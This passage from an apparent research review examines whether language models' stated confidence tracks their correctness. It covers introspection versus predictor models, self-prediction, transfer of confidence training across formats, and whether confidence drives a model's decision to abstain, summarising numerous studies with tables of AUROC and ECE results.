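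As a result, the plot of its confidence against its accuracy is U-shaped. Confidence is high where accuracy is near 1, lowest where accuracy is near chance, and high again on many questions where accuracy is near 0. Training made the model less confident when it favors no option strongly, but not when it strongly favors a wrong one. The Probe-SD model had the same weakness.

ECE would not reveal this, because a confidence of 0.78 is right on average for the group in the example. Someone who relies on the model would still have no warning about a fifth of its firmest answers. Yax and colleagues think such errors may be impossible to detect from the inside, since a false belief learned from the training text can produce the same internal signal as a true one. That may be too pessimistic for errors that contradict something else the model knows. A model could notice those by reasoning, but the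 models in their study answered without reasoning.

Stated confidence in untrained models can also reflect an internal state that has little to do with whether the answer is right. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had four models answer multiple-choice questions and rate their confidence. Later the models saw their answers again and chose whether to give each one to a user or say "I don't know". Their verbal confidence ratings predicted this choice better than they predicted correctness, with a median AUROC 0.13 higher. For token probabilities the difference was only 0.018.

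Some of this gap would arise even if the ratings measured only correctness, because a model may withhold every answer below a certain confidence. Kumaran therefore removed the part of the ratings that token probabilities could predict. The remainder still predicted whether the model would give or withhold an answer, but it was close to chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. A model's ratings can thus reflect its readiness to stand by an answer quite accurately while giving little information about whether the answer is right.

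### Another model as the predictor

If a model's confidence comes from access to its own state, another model with the same training data should predict its mistakes less well than it does. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, tested this on MMLU. They had models write free-form responses and used another model to grade these against the answer key. The graded responses formed each model's record. They then fine-tuned a predictor with LoRA on about 10,000 entries from one model's record and asked it whether that model would answer a new question correctly. The predictor's confidence is the probability it assigns to "yes".

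The clearest comparison is between Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, which have the same number of layers and the same hidden state size. Each learned to predict itself and the other, once from the question alone and once from the question and response.

| Model predicted | Predictor | Predictions right, question only | AUROC, question only | Predictions right, response shown | AUROC, response shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
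| Llama3-70B | Llama3-70B | 77.6% | 0.747 | 80.7% | 0.788 |
| Llama3-70B | Qwen2.5-72B | 78.2% | 0.753 | 84.4% | 0.875 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Qwen2.5-72B | 83.1% | 0.763 | 84.6% | 0.838 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Llama3-70B | 82.8% | 0.732 | 84.4% | 0.784 |

Given only the question, Llama correctly predicts whether it will answer correctly 77.6% of the time, and Qwen correctly predicts whether Llama will 78.2% of the time. Llama gets 78.3% of MMLU questions right, so always predicting a correct answer would do as well. Qwen also predicts Llama's success slightly better than Llama does when measured by AUROC, which is more informative than accuracy here.

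When the response is shown, Qwen's lead grows to 0.087. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's greater knowledge of the subjects (it answers 83.5% of MMLU questions correctly), which lets it recognise more of Llama's mistakes.

Qwen also predicts itself better than Llama predicts Qwen, which could come from self-knowledge or from Qwen being a better predictor in general. Averaging the two models' advantages at predicting themselves should roughly cancel any difference in general skill. With only the question shown, Llama's advantage is −0.006 and Qwen's is 0.031, an average of about 0.01. With the response shown, the average is about −0.02.

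The same calculation for two pairs of smaller models, using only the question, gives 0.005 and 0.009. All three averages are positive, which suggests a small advantage, but they are no larger than the expected sampling error in a single AUROC from about 3,500 test questions. So models had at most a slight advantage at predicting themselves before answering, and none once they could see the answer.

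Xiao and colleagues also tested five models as predictors without fine-tuning. Qwen3-8B was the best predictor of all five, with AUROCs from 0.794 to 0.844, the lowest of which was for predicting itself.

### Learning from other models' records

If much of the skill is general, training on other models' records should also help. Xiao and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on the records of eight models and compared it with versions trained only on the record of the model they had to predict.

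| Model predicted | AUROC, trained on that model's record | AUROC, trained on eight models' records |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B itself | 0.835 | 0.867 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 0.857 | 0.890 |
| Gemma3-27B | 0.811 | 0.865 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.853 | 0.876 |

Qwen3-8B predicted its own mistakes better after training on the mistakes of seven other models as well as its own. The predictor trained on all eight models also predicted Phi-3-mini's mistakes better than one trained on Phi-3-mini's own record, even though Phi-3-mini wasn't among the eight.

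To find out what the general predictor had learned, the researchers gave it less information. With only the question and the letter of the chosen option, its AUROC was 0.852. Removing the name of the model that had answered lowered this only to 0.847, so the predictor depended little on which model had answered.

When it saw only the question, the predictor trained on multiple models' records was still about two percentage points more accurate than one trained on a single model's record, which would make sense if models tend to find the same questions hard. Showing it the answer letter added seven points, compared with four for the single-record predictor, so the larger training set also made it better at using its own knowledge to judge answers.

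Xiao and colleagues conclude that confidence estimation is a skill learned from records of past performance and doesn't rely on introspection. This is useful to companies that want reliable confidence scores, because one small model can provide them for many others. But the comparison isn't enough to establish what happens inside a model trained on its own answers.

### Behaviour that models predict better than outsiders

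Models sometimes have a clear advantage at predicting themselves. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models about their responses to hypothetical prompts. For example, they asked a model what the second character of its response would be if asked to complete a given sentence. The model had to answer immediately, without writing out the response.

The researchers trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, then trained other models on the same number of examples of that behaviour. On new kinds of prompts, Llama 3.1 70B predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o predicted itself correctly 49.4% of the time, while Llama predicted GPT-4o correctly 36.6% of the time. Each model predicted itself better than the other model did, so greater general ability can't explain the gap. More data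 wouldn't have closed it, since GPT-4o's predictions of Llama stopped improving after about 10,000 examples.

In another experiment, Binder and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behaviour after it had learned to predict itself. They fine-tuned it on 1,000 responses from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no questions about hypothetical behaviour in the data. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. A model that had only memorised its earlier behaviour should have kept predicting that behaviour. Researchers could test trained confidence similarly by teaching a model new facts and checking whether its confidence rises on questions about them without further confidence training.

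Binder and colleagues suggest that the model simulates itself. Its early layers would produce the start of the response, and its later layers would extract the requested property. This would explain why models failed to predict properties of long responses, such as the main character of a story they would write. They can't produce a response that long in a single pass through the network.

The advantage also depends on the task. Llama correctly predicted whether it would change its answer after a hint or a challenge such as "Are you sure?" 74.5% of the time, while GPT-4o correctly predicted this about Llama 76.5% of the time. More recently, *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to judge claims about their own behaviour and about each other's. Neither model judged claims about its own behaviour better than the other model did.

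The conflict with the correctness results is smaller than it looks. The second character of a response depends only on the model, so a model can in principle predict it by simulating itself. Whether an answer is right also depends on the world, to which, as Binder and colleagues note, a model has no direct access. Self-simulation can show what the model would answer and how firmly, but not whether the answer is true. We would therefore expect a model to predict its own output consistency better than outsiders can, but to predict its correctness better only to the extent that its consistency differs from theirs and correlates with being right.

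### What equal scores leave open

A model's confidence may still depend on its internal state even if another model can predict its mistakes just as well as it can. Suppose models A and B each answer 60% of questions correctly, and on 80% of questions they are either both right or both wrong. Suppose also that B can identify exactly which questions it will answer correctly, has no other information about A, and predicts that A will succeed wherever B would. Its predictions would have an AUROC of 0.79, based entirely on B's information about itself.

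If A had equally good knowledge of itself, it would do better than B, so equal scores count against a strong signal that only A has, but they don't show that A's confidence comes from statistics about topics. If both models learned the same common facts from similar text and missed the same obscure ones, their hidden states may carry much the same information about whether a question is answerable. A's confidence could then depend entirely on its hidden state without giving A any advantage over B.

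Only an experiment that changes the model's internal state can settle whether its trained confidence comes from that state. In the work on Gemma described earlier, replacing a hidden state after the answer changed the stated confidence even though the text stayed the same. However, that model had no special confidence training. Another model might also have predicted Gemma's mistakes equally well, which would not contradict the effect of replacing the hidden state.

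Ashuach and colleagues found a small advantage for a model's own hidden states on factual questions where one model was right and the other wrong, but scores were low overall. The percentages they report imply that, on these questions in TriviaQA, a model's own probe had an average AUROC of only about 0.49 to 0.57, depending on the model. So even the model's own hidden states, read before it answered, barely predicted which of the two models would be right.

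Using only such questions also puts the outside model at a disadvantage. If B's hidden states contain a signal of B's own success, the probe will use it to predict A's success, and that prediction will be wrong on these questions because B succeeds only when A fails. A's advantage is still evidence of information specific to each model, since the selection would do no harm if B's states reflected only features of the question. But it overstates how much better A would be at predicting itself on ordinary questions, where most of the models had no advantage.

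Ashuach and colleagues also tested how much familiarity with a question's terms could explain. They reduced each question to its names and nouns, put these into a sentence of the form "This text discusses ...", and trained probes on the resulting hidden states. On the three sets of factual questions, these probes kept between 54% and 75% of the margin above chance achieved with the full questions. Names and nouns alone were therefore enough to predict a good deal about whether the model would answer correctly.

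It is unclear whether this counts as self-knowledge. A hidden state may reflect how well this particular model remembers a person, or how often the person appears in text generally, which any model could estimate. The two agree for famous and very obscure people, and differ only for people whom one model remembers and another doesn't.

### Controlling for signs of difficulty

One can also measure how hard a question looks and check whether a model's decisions carry any further information, instead of comparing two models. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, by Christopher Ackerman, used this method to test models from several companies without fine-tuning them. The models were tested on the original Delegate Game, which a later study at ICML 2026 used for training.

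Each model first took an ordinary test, then played a game in which it saw how a teammate had done on similar questions and chose whether to answer each new question or pass it to the teammate. To maximise the team's score, the model should pass along the questions it was likely to get wrong. It never had to state its confidence, so it could not simply imitate how people talk about being sure.

Ackerman then correlated these decisions with the model's results on the ordinary test, controlling for variables including the question's subject, its length and, for the science questions, how difficult people had rated it. For models whose token probabilities were available, he also controlled for the model's own judgment of how hard the question was for others, measured by its estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer.

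Many models still passed on more of the questions they had got wrong, but the effect was weak. Across 17 models and four sets of questions, the highest remaining correlation was 0.3. Correlations with the entropy of the model's option probabilities were higher, at nearly 0.5 for the best model. This fits the finding that trained confidence follows consistency more closely than accuracy, although these models had no confidence training.

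Signs of a question's difficulty often predicted whether a model would pass it on as well as the model's own uncertainty did, or better. Some of these signs were misleading, since nearly 30% of the features that significantly predicted passing a question on were associated with higher accuracy on the ordinary test. For example, several models tended to pass a factual question on if its answer was a number, although they were better than average at such questions. Those models were relying on a general idea of what is hard, when their own past accuracy would have been a better guide.

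The remaining correlations could underestimate self-knowledge. Some models, especially OpenAI's, tended not to pass questions on, even to a teammate with a perfect record. Models also answered differently in the game than on the ordinary test nearly 30% of the time, so their uncertainty may have changed too.

They could also overestimate it, because subject labels and length are only rough measures of difficulty. Ackerman acknowledges that he may not have removed every surface cue. A stricter control would add the success rate of several other models on each question, which would capture any difficulty that models share, even if nobody has thought to label it.

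## Do the gains carry over to other questions, other formats and the model's own decisions?

A representational change should help in every format that uses the changed hidden states, while a readout change may help only in the trained format. Researchers can test this by checking whether a model trained to state better confidence numbers also gets better at picking which of two questions it is more likely to answer correctly, and at deciding when not to answer.

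Transfer can also fail because the model has never practised expressing its information in the new format. This explanation is less likely if the model already scored above chance in that format before training, because it was then using some signal there, and a more informative version of that signal should raise the score without practice. Successful transfer is ambiguous too, since knowing which questions are hard helps in every format.

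### Training a model to report its consistency

In *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025) trained Llama-3.1-70B and OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini on two tasks. In the rating task, the model answers a question and states a confidence between 0 and 1. In the comparison task, it sees two questions, says which one it is more confident about, and then answers both.

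To construct the targets, the researchers asked the model each question ten times and counted how many of its answers matched the most common one. They then looked up how often the model was right at that level of agreement. If the model was right 35% of the time when eight of the ten answers matched, the target confidence was 0.35, plus or minus a little random noise. The target answer was the model's own most common answer, right or wrong, so training taught it no new facts. GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy on the subjects it had trained on rose by only about one point, which is within sampling error. For the comparison task, the correct choice was the question on which more of the model's answers matched.

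The table gives the results for the rating task. For the top three rows, the researchers trained a separate model on each question set and tested it on new questions from the same set. For the bottom three, they trained one model on all three sets and tested it on unfamiliar subjects. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, MetaMedQA covers medicine, and LegalBench covers law.

| Test questions | GPT-4.1-mini, AUROC | GPT-4.1-mini, ECE | Llama, AUROC | Llama, ECE |
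|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 0.52 → 0.68 | 0.61 → 0.05 | 0.51 → 0.73 | 0.54 → 0.06 |
| GSM8K | 0.53 → 0.76 | 0.75 → 0.04 | 0.62 → 0.83 | 0.66 → 0.04 |
| TriviaQA | 0.75 → 0.83 | 0.41 → 0.08 | 0.73 → 0.74 | 0.27 → 0.11 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.67 → 0.73 | 0.10 → 0.18 | 0.66 → 0.67 | 0.08 → 0.18 |
| MetaMedQA | 0.71 → 0.75 | 0.23 → 0.18 | 0.54 → 0.71 | 0.27 → 0.09 |
| LegalBench | 0.58 → 0.63 | 0.33 → 0.20 | 0.60 → 0.64 | 0.34 → 0.08 |

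The fall in ECE on GSM8K from 0.75 to 0.04 is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers had removed many questions on which all ten answers agreed. They did this to get a more even spread of agreement levels, but it also cut the accuracy of GPT-4.1-mini's most common answers from 46% to 23%, which made its high confidence look even more poorly calibrated.

The rise in AUROC from 0.53 to 0.76 is better evidence of a real change, although some of the gain could come from less rounding, since the original model mostly stated 0.85, 0.90 or 0.95. The trained model's confidence was also nearly as informative as the agreement among ten sampled answers. That agreement score had an AUROC of 0.80 on the GSM8K test questions and 0.71 on MMLU-Pro, where the trained confidence had 0.68.

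A model could learn to predict how consistent its answers will be without using its internal state. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, trained probes to predict from the prompt whether a Qwen2.5 model's ten answers to a question would disagree more than usual. They compared the probes with a classifier based only on which words the question contained, with rare words weighted more heavily. In the 11 combinations of model and factual question set that passed their checks, the word classifier's average AUROC was 0.81. Probes at the best layer reached 0.88, but the researchers chose that layer using the same questions, which inflates the probes' score. The words in a factual question were therefore enough to predict most of what these probes could predict about consistency. Words were less predictive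 on GSM8K, where the classifier's AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.63 and the best probes reached 0.68 to 0.75.

### Better numbers without better ranking

Steyvers and colleagues also trained GPT-4.1-mini to state its raw agreement score, without converting it to the accuracy observed at that score. Averaged over the three question sets, with a separate model for each, the results were:

| Model | AUROC | ECE |
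|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Trained on raw agreement | 0.76 | 0.30 |
| Trained on agreement converted to accuracy | 0.76 | 0.06 |

Including the models trained on all three sets together, the conversion lowered ECE by 0.27 and left AUROC unchanged within sampling error. The conversion is almost purely a rescaling, since the two kinds of target rank the questions in nearly the same order. It accounted for almost half of the total fall in ECE, while the whole gain in AUROC came from teaching the model to report its agreement.

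Leaving out the random noise during training had little effect on either score, but the model then used 12 different confidence values on TriviaQA, compared with 81 when it was trained with noise.

Ghosh and colleagues found a similar mismatch between ECE and informativeness in models without confidence training. On 842 questions, they compared confidence stated in words with agreement among samples, after calibrating both on other questions. Stated confidence had the lower ECE (0.033 against 0.068) but half the resolution (0.032 against 0.064). Stated confidence stayed close to the average accuracy, so its calibration error was low, but it separated right from wrong answers poorly.

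### Unfamiliar subjects

On TruthfulQA, GPT-4.1-mini's confidence became better at ranking right answers above wrong ones (its AUROC rose), but its ECE got worse. A likely reason is that the model had learned confidence levels that suited the training questions. It got between about a quarter and a half of those right, compared with about 80% on TruthfulQA, so the same levels would be too low there.

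Training on a single subject carried over less well. GPT-4.1-mini reached an AUROC of 0.68 on MMLU-Pro after training on MMLU-Pro, but only 0.55 after training on TriviaQA. Training on GSM8K lowered its AUROC on TriviaQA from 0.75 to 0.71. If the model had learned a general way to read out its consistency, that method should have worked on all three datasets, because the model has some level of consistency on every question. The results fit better with the model having learned to estimate how difficult questions are, or to read out its consistency in a way that depends on the subject.

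Reinforcement learning produced broader gains in Damani and colleagues' experiments. They trained a model with RLCR on HotpotQA and tested it on six other question sets, covering trivia, science, mathematics and everyday reasoning. Average AUROC rose from 0.54 for the base model to 0.68 for the RLCR model, and ECE fell from 0.40 to 0.21. Most of the test questions lacked the paragraphs that accompanied the training questions, so a habit of checking for missing paragraphs can't explain the improvement.

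Damani and colleagues also trained a separate copy of the base model to judge answers written by the model trained only for correctness. This classifier was nearly as good as RLCR on HotpotQA, with an AUROC of 0.66 against 0.69, but reached only 0.58 on the other sets. They suggest that RLCR may do better because a single model can judge its answers using the same internal representations that produced them. Writing about its uncertainty may also help, or the model may learn more robustly because its own answers keep changing during training. The comparison can't distinguish between these explanations, and the classifier judged a different model's answers from the ones RLCR rated.

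### From rating one answer to comparing two

In the comparison task, Steyvers and colleagues scored how often the model chose the question on which its samples agreed more. For pairs in which it answered exactly one question correctly, they also scored how often it chose that question. Chance is 0.5 for both.

Rating practice did not help GPT-4.1-mini compare unfamiliar questions. Its score for choosing the more consistent question fell by 0.02 (95% interval −0.04 to −0.01), and its score for choosing the question it got right did not change on average. Direct training on comparisons raised the consistency score on the same sets by 0.07, so the model had room to improve. That score started above chance, at 0.55 to 0.67, so the model was already using some signal to compare questions.

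Training on comparisons did not help with rating either. On unfamiliar subjects, AUROC changed by −0.02, with an interval that included zero. ECE stayed the same, which is unsurprising because comparison training involves no confidence numbers. There were a few signs of transfer on familiar subjects. For example, GPT-4.1-mini's ratings on MMLU-Pro improved from 0.52 to 0.60. But Llama's ratings on TriviaQA got worse, from 0.73 to 0.67.

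Steyvers and colleagues conclude that the two tasks are separate routines and don't express a single signal of uncertainty. Their results do count against a large improvement in a signal that both tasks use, and against the idea that the model had learned which questions are hard in a form it could use anywhere. The results fit well with a readout change that affects only the confidence number, and also with knowledge of difficulty that the model can apply only to prompts like those in training.

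The failed transfer can't rule out that training changed the representations the model forms after answering. The model rates an answer after writing it, but it chooses between two questions before answering either. Training could have strengthened a signal that appears only after the answer, like the one at the line break in Gemma. That signal would improve the ratings but be unavailable when the model compares the questions. A fairer test would let the model answer both questions before comparing them.

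The result also differs from the delegation experiments described earlier, in which practice at delegating questions improved Llama-3.1-8B's confidence reports. Those experiments compared the reports with the model's own uncertainty, which may be easier to predict across tasks than correctness.

Training on both tasks together improved ratings more than training on ratings alone. On unfamiliar subjects, AUROC was 0.03 higher in both GPT-4.1-mini and Llama, and ECE was lower by 0.04 and 0.03, respectively. For comparisons, training on both tasks raised GPT-4.1-mini's consistency score from 0.67 to 0.73 but lowered Llama's from 0.69 to 0.66.

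Steyvers and colleagues suggest that joint training encourages partly shared representations of uncertainty. But they measured only outputs, and they say future work should test whether the benefit comes from better sharing, better readout or both. Combining the tasks also gives the model more examples to learn from, which could help even if the tasks share no representations. The benefit isn't general, since Llama's comparisons were worse.

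### Changing the format

Ghosh and colleagues tested whether a model's confidence stays the same across formats, using five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights and no confidence training. Each model expressed its confidence as a number from 0 to 100, as one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", and by choosing whether to answer or pass. The researchers had decided in advance that a stable measure of confidence should give rank correlations of at least 0.60 between formats.

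| Formats compared | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Number and label | 0.13 |
| Number and answer-or-pass | −0.07 |
| Label and answer-or-pass | 0.25 |

The three prompts require different kinds of response, although Ghosh and colleagues describe them as slightly different templates. The low correlations are therefore better evidence about the effect of format than about the effect of rewording. They are also low partly because the number was 90 or higher in 87% of cases, which left little variation to correlate.

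The decisions to pass show a disagreement that a ceiling can't explain. A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer cost 2, and a pass scored 0. With a probability p of being right, answering earns an average of

p − 2(1 − p) = 3p − 2

points, which is positive whenever p is above 2/3. A model that is at least 90% confident should therefore always answer. The models passed on 26.8% of the questions for which they had stated 90 or higher. Either the stated number or the decision did not reflect the model's estimate of its chances, or the model failed to apply the scoring rule.

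These results make transfer between formats a demanding test. If the formats already use different signals, we can't expect training one to improve the others, even if it changes the hidden states behind the trained format. Training each format separately to match accuracy would make the formats agree more, but this would not show that they use the same signal, because the agreement would come from their shared training target.

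### Asking again

A model's confidence should not change much if a user asks the same question again. Tran (2026) tested this in *Not One Belief* with Qwen2.5-7B on 200 TriviaQA questions. After the model's first answer, the user asked it to answer again, agreed with it, or challenged it and supplied a wrong or right answer. Tran measured stated confidence, the average probability of the answer's tokens, P(True) and the output of a probe for correctness. The probe was trained on hidden states from the first answers and then frozen.

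The table gives the average change from the first answer to the second.

| User's second message | Accuracy | Stated confidence | Token probability | Frozen probe | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks again | −0.03 | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.15 | +0.01 |
| Agrees | −0.03 | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.15 | 0.00 |
| Challenges, gives a wrong answer | −0.15 | −0.17 | +0.02 | −0.03 | −0.26 |
| Challenges, gives the right answer | +0.25 | −0.15 | +0.09 | +0.17 | 0.00 |

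Only P(True) stays nearly constant when the user just asks again. The model's stated confidence falls after every message, even after the one that raises its accuracy by 25 points. Token probability may rise when the model repeats an answer because text already in the conversation is easier to predict.

Stated confidence fell only in Qwen2.5-7B. In Phi-4, it rose after all four messages. The more general result across models is that some measures show an increase in confidence while others do not.

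The probe seems to have tracked something other than truth. When the user asked again, the probe's reading rose by 0.38 on the answers that stayed wrong. The rise was still 0.32 when Tran trained the probe on other questions. Readings also rose when the model switched to the right answer, so the probe seems to track the answer the model settles on. Tran found support for this in Llama-3-8B, but the pattern did not hold on held-out questions in four other models.

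After a challenge with a wrong answer, the probe's AUROC fell from 0.85 to 0.65. The longer conversation could have shifted the hidden states, which can make an old probe's results misleading. Only training a new probe could show whether the information about correctness had become weaker or had only moved.

Calibration scores also depend on which measure of confidence researchers use. After the same challenge, ECE fell from 0.50 to 0.38 for stated confidence but rose from 0.23 to 0.41 for token probability. The model had no confidence training. Despite the drop in ECE, its average stated confidence was about 0.3 below its accuracy both before and after the challenge.

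### Claims and their negations

No published study seems to compare a model's probabilities for claims and their negations before and after confidence training. Such a test would be useful because the training objective rewards calibration but does not directly reward coherence between these probabilities.

The closest evidence from a language model trained to report its confidence is the finding, described earlier, that the RLCR model's confidence in competing answers was more consistent. Damani and colleagues report that its confidence also varied less among responses that reached the same answer. In both tests the model rated its own answers, as it had in training, whereas judging a negated claim would be a new task.

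Li and colleagues' comparison of Jev and Qwen3.8-27B is also relevant, because Jev's developer describes the model as trained for calibrated decisions. The comparison covered 480 pairs of questions. In each pair, one question asked whether a label applied to a text and the other asked whether it did not.

| Source of probability | Average distance of the sum from 1 | Pairs off by more than 0.1 | Both answers on the same side of 0.5 |
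|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.064 | 19.0% | 32 |
| Qwen, stated probability | 0.122 | 11.9% | 57 |
| Qwen, probability of the first token | 0.293 | 66.5% | 200 |

Jev is the most coherent on average. Errors above 0.1 are less common in Qwen's stated probabilities than in Jev's, but they are larger when they occur. Random variation between repeated requests accounts for only about a fifth of Jev's average error.

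We can't attribute Jev's advantage to confidence training, because the two models differ in many other ways and nobody outside the company can test Jev without that training. General-purpose models can also be coherent. Li and colleagues cite a comparison with human judges in which GPT-5's probabilities for a claim and its opposite added up to almost exactly 1. They also cite work in which reducing calibration error left violations of the probability rules unchanged.

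Even if a before-and-after test found an improvement, rescaling could explain it. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.9 to both a claim and its negation, so that the sum exceeds 1 by 0.8. Training that lowers every 0.9 to 0.5 makes the sum 1, although the model still can't tell the claim from its negation. Researchers should therefore compare the trained model with a rescaled version of the original. In a related control, Li and colleagues looked only at pairs where Jev and Qwen gave the claim similar probabilities. Jev's probabilities were still more coherent than Qwen's first-token probabilities.

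Incoherent forecasts can also be repaired from outside the model when it is used, without further training. *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?* describes earlier work by Paleka and colleagues that does this.

### Does confidence guide what a model does?

A model that has an internal estimate of its chances of being right should be able to use it when deciding whether to answer. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested this in GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B and large models from DeepSeek and Qwen, without giving them any confidence training. Each model answered 1,000 factual questions with four options, and the researchers calculated its confidence from the probability of the option it chose. They then asked the same questions with a fifth option that let the model abstain.

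GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions and answered 69.1% of the rest correctly, up from 63.7% when it had to answer every question. Its earlier confidence predicted when it would abstain, with an effect about ten times as large as that of question difficulty, features of the wording, or how easily a search found relevant text. This suggests that the model doesn't abstain just because a question looks hard. But confidence left most of the variation in abstention unexplained, with a pseudo-R² of 0.106, where 1 is a perfect fit.

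The researchers also told the models to abstain if their confidence was below a given threshold. They estimated the threshold at which GPT-4o would abstain half the time as roughly

T = 1.80 × confidence − 97.6

with both in per cent. A model that followed the instruction exactly would have T equal to its confidence. At a confidence of 80%, GPT-4o already abstained half the time when the threshold was only 46%. It therefore used its confidence but was much more cautious than instructed.

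To test causation, the researchers steered Gemma's hidden states towards high or low confidence. Gemma abstained on 66.5% of questions with the strongest push towards low confidence and on 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence. This shows that the steering direction controls abstention, but the result is less surprising given how they found that direction. They contrasted cases in which the model strongly preferred its best answer to abstaining with cases in which it preferred it only slightly, so the direction may represent a preference for the "abstain" option as well as confidence in the answer. The same problem affects their finding that 67% of the effect came from probability moving between abstaining and answering, because that probability largely determines the choice.

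In all four models, stated confidence helped to predict abstention even after accounting for the option probabilities, although it was worse than those probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the decision to abstain draws on a richer internal state than either measure captures. But a probe of Gemma's internal state just before the answer predicted correctness only weakly, with an AUROC of 0.59.

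Kumaran's finding, described earlier, also held for four reasoning models. Their stated confidence predicted whether they would commit to an answer better than it predicted whether the answer was correct, with a median difference in AUROC of 0.16. In Gemma 4 31B, the researchers probed the hidden state right after the answer, before they had mentioned the option to withhold it. The probe predicted the model's later decision with an AUROC of 0.94, but correctness with only 0.66. At the end of the question, before the model answered, the AUROCs were 0.68 and 0.53, so most of this information appeared with the answer.

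Kumaran then steered Gemma 4 along the part of the stated-confidence direction that was perpendicular to the direction for option probabilities. Steering towards low confidence made the model withhold more answers. Stated confidence and the decision to answer therefore seem to share an internal cause, which is linked more closely to the model's readiness to commit to an answer than to whether the answer is correct.

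In Tran's experiment, Qwen2.5-7B was offered the chance to abstain. It abstained on 94% of the questions it had twice answered wrongly, but also on 62% of those it had twice answered correctly. Treated as a confidence score with two values, this choice separates wrong answers from correct ones with an AUROC of 0.66.

None of these abstention experiments used a model trained to state calibrated confidence. If such training improves the internal state that Kumaran identified, the model should also get better at choosing which answers to withhold. If the training changes only how the model converts that state into a stated confidence, the model could state a confidence of 0.25 in an answer and still give it.
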